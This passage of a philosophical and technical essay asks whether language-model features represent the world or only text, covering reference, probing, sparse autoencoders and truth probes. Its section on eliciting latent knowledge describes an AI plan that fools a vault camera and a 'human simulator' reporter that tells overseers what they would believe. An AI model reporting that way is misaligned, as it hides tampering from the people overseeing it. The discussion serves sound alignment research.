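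They support the distinction with their own thought experiment, in which an implant records everything a person perceives and does, and a network learns to predict the recordings of millions of people. The network would link words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but it would still have only records produced by people's lives. This casts doubt on another of Goldstein and Levinstein's replies, that models which also process images have the sensory grounding that text-only models lack. Images may carry more information about dogs than text does, but they leave open the same question of whether the model represents the dog or the record of it.

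Coelho Mollo and Millière think causal and informational relations can run through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A language model is one more link in that chain of testimony. But like information in Dretske's sense, such relations do not allow for misrepresentation, even if a system exploits them. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to the system's history of selection or learning for a norm that determines what a state is supposed to respond to.

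Training a model to predict the next token provides a norm that concerns only language. If a novel says "it rained", training corrects a model that expected "it snowed", although neither happened. Later training can provide a different norm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rank highly more likely. The ranking criteria often include truthfulness, so what the model learns depends partly on facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that one function of a model trained this way is to produce true statements, and that it misrepresents when it produces a false one.

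Rewarding true answers supplies a norm that the informational account lacks, but the norm is again connected to the world only through people's judgments, because people can reward only what they believe is true. The norm also applies directly to answers, so a further argument would have to show that a particular feature contributes to true answers by tracking rain rather than what most passages say about rain.

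Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which their makers define, and do not represent the world directly. One of his reasons is that tokens are often meaningless pieces of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" in "undesired", which do not stand for parts of anything in the world. This is a weak reason, since the letters of "Venus" don't stand for parts of Venus either. A better reason he gives is that developers select texts and then train models for particular uses, such as conversation. But he is asking what a whole model represents when people use it as a tool, like a map. A model could represent appropriate writing in that sense and still contain features that represent rain.

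### Borrowing reference from a community

A very different view is that a word can refer to something even if its user has almost no correct information about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Everything substantial that Luke believes about "Peano" fits Gödel better, so his beliefs cannot make the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in holding that the word's history does so, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

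People wrote the sentences in a model's training data using words that already referred to things. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of Luke's sentence, the trail would not refer to anyone, because it lacks this history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of experience does not prevent reference, but they leave open whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community in the sense that reference requires.

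In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that information about the world does not pass to models through human writing. They cite Kripke's requirement that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen, who anticipated the objection, reply that the intention cannot be very demanding, since small children use names successfully, and that nobody has shown a model could not have it.

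Hattiangadi and Schoubye also criticize Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 theory, which does not require intention. On this theory, a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. Either the vector has no dominant source, or the source is a famous boxer, and a message to another Muhammad about his credit score would refer to the boxer. This is less of a problem for later layers than for the model's starting vector because, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a token's vector in later layers also depends on the words before it. It is harder to answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general objection that a vector may have a dominant cause without representing it, since most effects do not represent their causes.

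Even if a model's words inherit their reference, its features may not. People have used the word "dog" and passed it on for centuries, but no community has done this with the feature D. D could inherit reference only from the words that activate it or the words it makes more probable. A theory would have to specify which of those words matter, which again requires choosing between "dogs" and "dogs or wolves" as D's content.

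Fodor's account of deference applies more naturally to internal states. Putnam had said that people who cannot tell elms from beeches use "elm" to refer to whatever tree the experts take it to refer to. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor argues that such people use the experts as instruments. Someone can find out whether a liquid is an acid by using litmus paper, and whether a tree is an elm by asking a botanist. Both methods make the person's thoughts covary with the thing in question, and on Fodor's theory content depends on that connection. What the botanist means by "elm" matters only insofar as it makes the botanist's answers reliable.

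On this view, the writers of training data could be instruments through which a feature covaries with dogs or rain. In the earlier example, the instrument detects 90% of rainy days and gives a false reading on 5% of dry ones. However, people who rely on experts choose them, show them a particular tree and stop asking those who are often wrong. A model trained to predict text does none of this. Training rewards it equally for correctly predicting what a careless witness writes and what a careful one writes. The model may learn to distinguish the two because they write differently, but nothing in the training favours the careful witness's view of the weather.

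### Places, dates and colours

Researchers have looked for information about the world in text-trained models, mainly in domains with a clear structure. The best-known example is Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of the Llama-2 models. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, linear probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and more than 80% of the variation in the years in which historical figures died. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same directions worked for both cities and landmarks, and that some individual neurons reliably encoded location or date.

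Earlier work found weaker effects in the same direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, who tested whether language models encode the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

Colour is a harder test, since a text-trained model has never received an image. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with a three-dimensional map of how similar colours look to people. Williams describes the match as modest but statistically significant. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB values, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and asked for the values of other colour words. After examples of reds, GPT-3 could also give suitable values for blues. It did similarly well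 with directions. It learned from a few examples to say where a marked square lay in a grid of characters, and it could generalise from north and east to south and west.

These results are good evidence that activations covary with the world's structure, but much of that structure is already in the text. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that one can roughly estimate the locations of American cities from how their names occur together in newspapers. Williams likewise points out that a match with colours could be a side effect. If people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, a model that captures those contexts will also match the colours, whether or not it uses that match.

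Many researchers take these findings to show that the models represent space, time or colour by sharing their structure, as a map shares the structure of a city. In such a structural correspondence, one can pair internal states with things so that relations between the states match relations between the things. For instance, values along a probe direction might be higher for places further east.

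Philosophers have long known that such correspondences are too easy to find. Three activations in increasing order match Lisbon, Rome and Warsaw by longitude, but they match three kings by date or three stones by weight equally well. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928 that a structure fits any collection with enough members if one may choose any relation between them. GPT-3 also did well on Patel and Pavlick's grids after they rotated the directions, so that the correct answers no longer matched the usual meanings of "left" and "right". Its internal structure fitted both arrangements, and only the examples in the prompt linked it to one of them.

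Williams therefore requires that the system exploit a correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things in question. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of sensitivity in 2024. A model could answer a question about the capital of Poland by adding a certain vector to its activations, which changed its output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often changed "China" to "Beijing" or "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model evidently uses a relation between vectors, but that relation could correspond to the one between countries and their capitals, or to the one between country names and the names that usually accompany them.

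### Convergence between language and vision models

If a model trained on text and a model trained on images developed the same structure, the text alone could not explain the shared structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. Li and colleagues could map one kind of representation onto the other with linear transformations, and larger models had more similar structures.

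In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve because they approximate the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain how researchers measure this similarity. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the number K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the similarity of the activations they produce in model f. Models f and g are aligned if K_f and K_g are similar across many pairs of inputs. For example, an image model and a language model would be aligned if photographs that were close together in the image model had captions that were close together in the language model. By Huh and colleagues' own measure, language and vision models reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

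The argument resembles the one from three independent reports. Photographs and sentences distort the world in different ways, so if models of both agree, the best explanation may be their common source, the world. But photographs and sentences are only partly independent, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so human interests are also a common source.

Landau and Keren object that alignment cannot determine content, because it does not solve the disjunction problem. Two models whose features fired on exactly the same dogs and wolves would be aligned whether those features meant "dogs" or "dogs or wolves". They accept that convergence shows that models organize information in similar ways, but deny that it shows what the models represent or that the models are recovering the structure of reality.

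Gröger and colleagues (2026) question the measurements. Landau and Keren report that Gröger's team proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. This could happen when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. If each comparison has a 1% chance of reaching a certain score by luck, and the comparisons are independent, two models with 12 layers each have a 76% chance of reaching it at least once. With 48 layers each, they are almost certain to. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effect of size, much of the reported alignment disappeared. Some local similarities remained, which they called an "Aristotelian" form of convergence.

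The remaining similarities are still evidence that training on text can recover some structure that images share. They support a claim about covariation that is weaker than the one Huh and colleagues made. Ryder could use them as evidence about what explains a feature's tuning, but to draw a conclusion about the feature's content, he would have to add his theory that this explanation determines the content.

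### Separating the text from the world

To find out what a model is tracking, researchers need cases in which the text and the world differ. Williams suggests using capital cities, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the activations in one layer so that their structure more closely matched the real relation between countries and capitals, and then adjust them to match the pattern of words instead. If the first adjustment improved the model's performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits the correspondence between its activations and the world.

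The result depends on what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people had not yet heard and still wrote "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would be a success for a model whose task is to predict text, but a failure for one whose task is to answer truthfully. Williams argues that training history determines the task, so researchers should judge a model trained only on prediction by how well it predicts, even when they are testing for a correspondence with the world. Such a model might still represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write about them.

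Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then moved the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that they judged answers by whether they were true, although both models were trained only on prediction, and that they did not test the rival adjustment towards the pattern of words.

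Even a complete version of the experiment would rule out only the textual pattern that the researchers had tried. To go further, they could simulate the weather in an imaginary town, generate reports with known rates of error and copying, and train networks on the reports alone. Because they would have a record of both the weather and the reports, they could test a feature on passages in which most reports were wrong but other details, such as a full reservoir, indicated the actual weather. They could also compare its response to three independent reports with its response to three copies of one report. A feature that tracked the weather itself should respond more strongly to the independent reports, as long as the network could tell which reports were copies, while a feature that merely counted reports would respond equally to both.

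No probe or intervention on a network can distinguish two worlds that produce the same writing. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets could have written the same sentences about what they called "water". Two networks with the same initial weights and the same training on those sentences would be identical, so any test would give the same result in both. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth because the word has a different history on each planet. Anyone who says the same about a feature in the two networks has to rely on where the training sentences came from.

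## Which circumstances fix a feature's content

The origin of a network's training text is only one of the circumstances that might determine what its features are about. Almost any state will respond to the wrong thing in some circumstances, so a theory based on covariation or causation has to specify when the relation must hold. The usual strategy is to let certain circumstances fix the content and count wrong responses outside them as errors.

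### Channel conditions

In a simple pressure gauge, gas pushes a piston against a spring. The needle moves a distance x = AP/k, where P is the pressure, A the piston's area and k the spring's stiffness. While k stays constant, each reading corresponds to exactly one pressure, so the needle carries information about the pressure. If k sometimes fell by up to a tenth, a reading of 100 could come from any pressure from 90 to 100. An engineer who connected the gauge to a known pressure could use the same needle to measure the spring's stiffness.

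Dretske calls the spring's stiffness a channel condition. On his account, roughly, a condition that a signal depends on belongs to the channel if it generates no new information, either because it doesn't in fact vary or because the receiver already knows its value. The stiffness still counts as a channel condition if the spring could weaken but never does, whereas a spring that sometimes weakens is a second source of variation.

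A network's frozen weights meet this requirement well, since only the passage varies during ordinary use. The supply of passages is harder to classify. If a collection contains no passages about wolves, one could treat their absence as a channel condition, and D's firing would then make it certain that a passage is about dogs. In a collection where passages about wolves cause a tenth of D's firings, their absence can't be a channel condition. Dretske's rule gives different results for the two collections and doesn't specify which one matters.

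Channel conditions also can't explain error on their own. When a gauge's spring weakens, its reading stops carrying exact information about the pressure, so the theory needs a further step to explain why the reading still has a content that can be wrong.

### Normal conditions

Stampe offered such a step with his "fidelity conditions", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with tree rings. In normal weather, a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years. If one season was too harsh for growth, a thirteen-year-old tree has only twelve rings. They still represent twelve years, the age that would have produced them in normal weather, so they misrepresent the tree's age.

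For a language model, normal conditions might include correct spelling and enough context. Suppose D fires on a fragment about a pack moving off at dusk, but would stop firing if the passage went on to mention wolves. The firing is then a mistake caused by poor conditions. If D instead fires even on a complete, well-written article about wolves, Stampe's approach suggests that D represents members of the dog family, which seems reasonable.

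However, requiring normal conditions does not exclude riddles whose answer is a dog, since such riddles are not abnormal. It also does not exclude the intermediate links in a causal chain, such as the words on the page. Fodor raised two further difficulties in 1984. First, even if only dogs trigger a state in good light, its content might be "dog in good light". Second, even if it does mean "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think it means the same in bad light, where foxes trigger it too. Calling the good light normal doesn't supply that reason. Some philosophers look for it in functions that natural selection or learning has given the state.

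### The learning period

Dretske's example of the child who calls an airplane a bird relies on a period of learning that fixes a state's content. For example, a teacher might show a learner dogs under good conditions and correct the learner's mistakes until an internal state responds only to dogs. If a fox later triggers that state, the learner has mistaken the fox for a dog.

Fodor objected that learning has no principled end. A child uses a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and may keep adjusting its use for life. The boundary matters because, under the theory, a fox encountered during learning helps fix the content, but one encountered afterwards causes an error.

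Networks provide a partial answer because their learning has a definite end, unlike a child's. During pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, passages activate the model's features and also change its weights. Once the weights are frozen, passages only activate features. But this boundary may still be arbitrary, since engineers may stop training when they have used up their computing budget, and D may have settled into its present form long before.

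Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the same weights again. If it counts as learning, D's content stays provisional as long as somebody might fine-tune the model.

### Changes within a conversation

A model can also adapt to its prompt while its weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in, and trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They then calculated a margin,

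Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, q a question, a⁺ its factual answer and a⁻ its non-factual one. If the margin is negative, the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round overall.

On new questions with no earlier conversation, the margin was positive. It became negative after a short exchange in which a user announced "opposite day" and two sample questions received false answers. The researchers suspected that the probe was detecting whichever answer the model was expected to give, so they trained new probes on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

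The new probes still worked on general questions after long conversations about the model's consciousness or about chakras, the supposed centres of spiritual energy. But the margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched between positive and negative as the speaker changed.

The model's own answers changed too. These percentages show how often they were correct, and do not measure the probes:

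| Questions | No earlier conversation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99% | 12% after the opposite-day prompt |
| general facts | 99% | 95% after either long conversation |
| consciousness | 86% | 36% after the conversation about consciousness |
| chakras | 78% | 0% after the conversation about chakras |

Clearly fictional stories had much weaker effects, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, changed little. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role, but they tested few conversations and did not establish the mechanism.

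If this adaptation counts as learning, the direction's content may reverse within a conversation, in which case the reversed scores are not errors. If only changes to the weights count, the direction keeps its content and misrepresents the answers about chakras. The direction may also have always represented something other than factuality that coincided with it on the questions used to train the probe. The opposite-day result makes this plausible for the original probe. One reason to count only weight changes as learning is that the effects of a prompt disappear when the prompt is removed. But this is still a decision about what counts as learning, and Fodor asked Dretske to justify that decision.

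### A fox before the end of training

Fodor's other objection would apply even if learning had a clear end. Suppose a learner meets no foxes during training, and a fox triggers the state the day after training ends. A fox on the last day of training would have triggered it too. One could therefore say that the learned state means "dog or fox", and that the learner's response to the fox is correct.

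Freezing the weights doesn't help with this. If a model's training data never mentioned wolves, researchers can still load a copy saved shortly before training ended and give it a passage about them. If feature D fires, the network was disposed to respond to wolves before training ended.

A network trained on many passages about wolves might have learned to tell them from dogs, but its history would differ from that of the network whose content the defender is trying to explain. Fodor pointed out that appealing to a teacher's intention that the learner acquire the concept of a dog explains content by something that already has content. Pretraining avoids this problem because its training rule refers only to the next token, but for the same reason the rule does not favor "dogs" over "dogs or wolves" as the feature's content.

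### Can anyone specify ideal conditions?

Boghossian argues that no one can specify, without using semantic terms, a situation in which only the thing a state represents can cause that state. He starts from Fodor's own point that almost anything can prompt a thought, given suitable background beliefs. Someone in Australia might see a currawong clearly, believe that Australia has no currawongs, and conclude that the bird is a magpie.

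Ideal conditions would therefore have to exclude every misleading set of beliefs:

not B₁, and not B₂, and not B₃, and so on without end.

Checking that a physical condition excludes B₁ requires knowing what makes a physical state the belief B₁, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Boghossian concludes that even if someone found the right conditions by luck, they could never show that they had.

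For a language model, earlier text can play the role of background beliefs. If a prompt explains that a company calls its delivery vans "huskies", a clear report about a van might activate D. A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible contexts is finite, but deciding which of them are misleading about dogs is still a semantic question.

One way to specify a network's circumstances without semantic terms is to point to a set of files. "The passages in these files" doesn't presuppose what any passage or feature means. But if the files include articles about wolves or vans that activate D, those articles are part of D's normal circumstances too. So a defender apparently can't both describe the circumstances in non-semantic terms and guarantee that only dogs activate D in them.

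### Pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment

A model's normal circumstances might be those of pretraining, fine-tuning or deployment. Suppose that the pretraining data don't mention wolves, and D fires there on passages about all kinds of dogs. A company then fine-tunes the model on messages from pet owners, in which D fires only on pet dogs. Assume for simplicity that fine-tuning doesn't change how D responds to a given passage. A wildlife agency then uses the model, and D fires on 900 passages, of which 200 are about pet dogs, 70 about other dogs and 630 about wolves.

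The candidates for feature D's content are "pet dogs", "dogs" and "dogs or wolves". Following Dretske's idea of digital form, we can take the content to be the narrowest of these conditions that held whenever D fired in the chosen circumstances.

| Circumstances that fix the content | Content of D | Errors among the agency's 900 firings |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining | dogs | 630 |
| fine-tuning | pet dogs | 700 |
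| deployment at the agency | dogs or wolves | 0 |

The same firings can be mostly wrong or entirely right, depending on which circumstances are chosen. Rupert's rule is less sensitive to this choice. If D fires on 90% of passages about dogs and 30% of passages about wolves, the agency must have had 300 dog passages and 2,100 wolf passages, but dogs would still be the more efficient cause of D's firing.

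The best argument for pretraining is that it probably created most of the connections that make D respond as it does. Fine-tuning usually involves much less text, but it comes later and can change what the rest of the network does with D. Deployment matters most to the people who rely on the model. But if deployment fixes content, this rule makes error impossible, and features in two identical copies of the model could have different contents because one copy is used at the agency and the other in a pet shop.

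### One meaning with mistakes

Researchers call a feature polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue that such a feature may have only one meaning and sometimes misrepresent the input. Their example is a network that removes noise from images. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network might activate its representation of a horse and restore the picture as if it showed a horse. Researchers who had found the true horse representation could then conclude, from when it fires, that it means "horse, or cow at night".

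This is a useful warning against inferring several meanings from a list of firings. But without an independent test for mistakes, a researcher could use the same argument to defend any label they favour. Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training optimised the representation to do, though Wentworth is not sure this is the right approach.

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* replies that bad predictions reveal a mistake. An observer who confidently expects a flashlight to show a horse is wrong if it shows a cow. But if the observer considers a horse's brown coat and a cow's spots equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the observer's state.

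This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, which one can apply to D with invented figures. Suppose the next word is always "barked" or "howled", and "barked" is right in 90% of passages about dogs and 10% of those about wolves. When D fires, the model could give "barked" a probability of 90%, or it could give each word 50%.

| Prediction when D fires | Average error on dogs (bits) | Average error on wolves (bits) |
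|---|---|---|
| 90% "barked" | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| 50% "barked" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the model makes the confident prediction, D's firings on wolves cause large errors, which supports the content "dogs". If those were the only two options, training would favour the confident prediction as long as wolves caused less than about 21% of D's firings. This partly answers Fodor's objection about the fox, because wolves could appear in training and activate D without becoming part of its content.

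But a single bad prediction isn't enough to show that D was wrong. When a passage about a dog continues with "howled", the confident model has an error of 3.3 bits, even though D was right about the topic. The test therefore has to compare groups of passages, and someone has to choose the groups.

Another comment is that training may not put any pressure on individual features to have neat meanings. A network could recognise objects perfectly using features that each respond to an odd mixture of things, if it combined them properly. For example, D might respond to dogs and wolves, another feature to dogs and cats, and a later layer might respond only when both fire. D's firings on wolves would then do no harm, and there would be little reason to call them mistakes.

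### Errors in the measuring instrument

The method used to find a feature may also cause its odd firings. Another commenter points out that a network's own cat detector might ignore raccoons while the corresponding feature in a sparse autoencoder fires on them. In that case, the circumstances in which engineers trained the network and those in which researchers fit the autoencoder both matter.

Chance also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted autoencoders to the same model on the same data, varying only the random starting weights. When they fitted autoencoders with about 131,000 features to Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. So if autoencoders fitted to different texts learn different features, the texts are not necessarily the cause.

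The amount of training data strongly affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference version fitted to activations from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. But the autoencoders fitted to less data often reconstructed the activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

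The choice of activations matters too. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples gave better scores for automatic labels in 79% of comparisons, while random samples generally preserved the model's predictions better. A researcher who chose the varied sample for its label scores would move away from the mix of text the model usually runs on.

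In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared datasets by how many features each pair shared. For the 2.8-billion-parameter version of the language model Pythia, pairs shared 29% of their features when trained on text that Pythia had generated itself, but 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions. For the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 71% and 61%. For five other models, however, a public collection called the Pile gave slightly more stable features than the model's own text. These results show how stable features are within each dataset, but not how much they differ between datasets.

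### Weak activations

A label based on a feature's strongest activations can miss what causes the weaker ones. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, has many weak activations on text about other things. A theorist might call these activations mistakes, include their causes in the feature's content, or attribute the activations to the autoencoder.

The weak firings may also be too weak to represent the bridge as present. Suppose D's effect on the score for "leash" is proportional to D's value, and a value of 7 multiplies the odds of the word by about 7.4. A value of 0.4 then multiplies them by only about 1.12. If "leash" really is 12% more likely in passages where D has a value of 0.4, the weak firing improves the prediction, even though most of those passages are not about dogs.

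Researchers could apply Harding's test to D's weak activations alone by setting them to zero. If predictions improved, that would suggest the weak activations were mistakes. If predictions got worse, that would suggest the label leaves out something useful. If predictions didn't change, the weak activations might be artefacts of the autoencoder or values that later layers don't use.

### Evidence for choosing circumstances

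Some choices of circumstances have a reason behind them. The weights can be held fixed because they don't vary during use, and only causes that arrive through the input need count because the input is a real boundary of the network. Experiments could partly settle the choice between pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers could compare copies of a model saved before and after fine-tuning to see when D acquired its present causes and effects. If fine-tuning had barely changed them, that would be a reason to think that pretraining, rather than fine-tuning, fixes D's content.

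Choosing one customer's deployment is a stipulation, and so is choosing a firing threshold that corresponds to nothing in the network. Choosing the text used to fit an autoencoder is also a stipulation, unless researchers can show that other suitable texts lead to the same features. To show this, they would need to fit several autoencoders to each text and check that the features differ no more between texts than between autoencoders fitted to the same text.

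More data from the same circumstances may not help. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In data without wolves, "dogs" and "dogs or wolves" are just as hard to tell apart. Researchers would have to introduce wolves and observe both how D responds and how it affects the model's predictions.

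They could also continue training with wolves included. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests defining a state's function by the selection it will face in the future. On this definition, D's firings on wolves were mistakes if further training removes them, and D was a detector of dogs or wolves if further training preserves them. Oddly, this makes D's present content depend on whether anyone trains the model again and how many wolves they include. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the existing network. If D stopped firing on wolves across a wide range of training mixtures, that would suggest those firings had been interfering with its work.

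## Representing truth or representing what humans would say

Data without wolves cannot separate "dogs" from "dogs or wolves", and statements that people get right cannot separate truth from common opinion. Most of what people write about settled matters is true, so a feature that tends to fire on true statements will also tend to fire on statements that most people accept. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 statements, and truth and opinion agree on 900 of them:

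| | Most people accept it | Most people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

A perfect detector of opinion fires on the 500 statements that most people accept. Used as a truth detector, it classifies 900 of the 1,000 statements correctly, or 90%. A truth detector with random errors could get the same score. Testing both on the 100 disputed statements, on which most people are wrong, would distinguish them. The noisy truth detector would classify roughly 90 of these correctly, and the opinion detector none.

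The scores also depend on who labels the statements. If the labellers share the common mistake on k of the 100 disputed statements, a perfect truth detector matches 1,000 − k labels and a perfect opinion detector matches 900 + k. The opinion detector therefore scores higher when k is more than 50.

Leaving out controversial statements makes the problem worse. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to train and test a probe. On such facts, they note, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. In the example, a detector of statements that are both true and generally accepted would score 95%, missing only the 50 unpopular truths.

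### Translating or simulating

The best-known version of the problem involves a camera instead of written text. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system's predictor takes a camera's footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever plan leads to footage that people rate highly. A plan that lets a thief tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake could produce excellent footage, but to predict that footage accurately, the predictor must somehow have registered the tampering.

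Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can reliably answer these questions only for plans simple enough to follow, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those plans. The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

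Both reporters give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Any mistake in the human answers favours the simulator, because it would copy the mistake. The reporters' answers differ only when the tampering would fool people, which is when the answers matter most.

Rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state would count against the simulator, which ignores most of that state, but a reporter could be sensitive to the state without reporting what it represents. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would work out which situations a person would consider possible, then use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one of them.

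### What the feature tracks and what the probe reads

With a language model, a probe takes the reporter's place. Which of the model's features the probe reads is a different question from what those features track. A model could have separate features that perfectly track truth and opinion, and a probe trained to find truth could still mostly read the opinion features.

To see how, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 if most people accept the statement and −1 if they reject it. Suppose the relevant activations are the two numbers (t, 2b), so that opinion has twice as large an effect as truth. On the 900 undisputed statements, t and b are equal. Common training methods favour small weights, and the smallest weights that give an output of t on these statements are 0.2 and 0.4. The probe's output is therefore

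0.2t + 0.4(2b) = 0.2t + 0.8b.

On a disputed statement, b = −t, so the probe outputs −0.6t and gives the wrong answer every time, even though the activations contain the right one. If the researchers add disputed statements with correct labels to the training data, the smallest weights that work are 1 for t and 0 for b, and the probe's output depends only on the truth.

A probe's failure and its success on undisputed statements are therefore equally weak evidence about whether a model has a truth feature.

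### What each theory would count as decisive

On Dretske's strict definition, a feature that fires on even one false statement does not indicate truth, and one that fires on even one statement that most people reject does not indicate common opinion. A feature that fires only on statements that are both true and widely accepted indicates both, and Dretske's rule about digital form would make the combination its content. Since real features sometimes fire in error, most would probably indicate neither.

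A rule based on mutual information compares totals instead. The perfect opinion detector carries 1 bit about opinion and 0.53 bits about truth. Another feature might be right about the 900 undisputed statements and match the truth on 60 of the disputed ones. If its errors fall equally on true and false statements, it carries 0.76 bits about truth and 0.67 about opinion, so the rule selects truth. As with the base rates for D, a different selection of disputed statements could reverse this result.

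Testing for asymmetric dependence requires editing the network. Researchers would measure how much more the feature fires on true statements than on equally popular false ones, and how much more it fires on popular statements than on unpopular ones with the same truth value. For each difference, they would then find the smallest edit that removes it and check whether the other remains. If removing the response to popularity also removed the response to truth, but not the reverse, the feature would be a candidate for representing opinion. If neither response depended on the other, the feature would not meet Fodor's conditions for representing either truth or opinion.

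All three become harder to apply if the alternative to truth is what a careful person would say rather than what most people say. Most people have no opinion on whether 23 × 47 = 1,081, but a careful person would work it out and agree. The human simulator reasons in the same way, so it gives answers even for statements that nobody has ever made. Those answers differ from the truth only where a careful person would go wrong.

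### Early truth probes

The first experiments mostly used undisputed statements. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave two small language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, true and false statements on six topics. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of a single layer, and tried five layers from the 16th to the 32nd, which is the last. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, so it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of a single topic. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probes were 71% accurate, compared with 53% for asking the model directly after giving it five examples.

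Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that these statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. It might have been whether a sentence mentions things that belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do with or without a "not".

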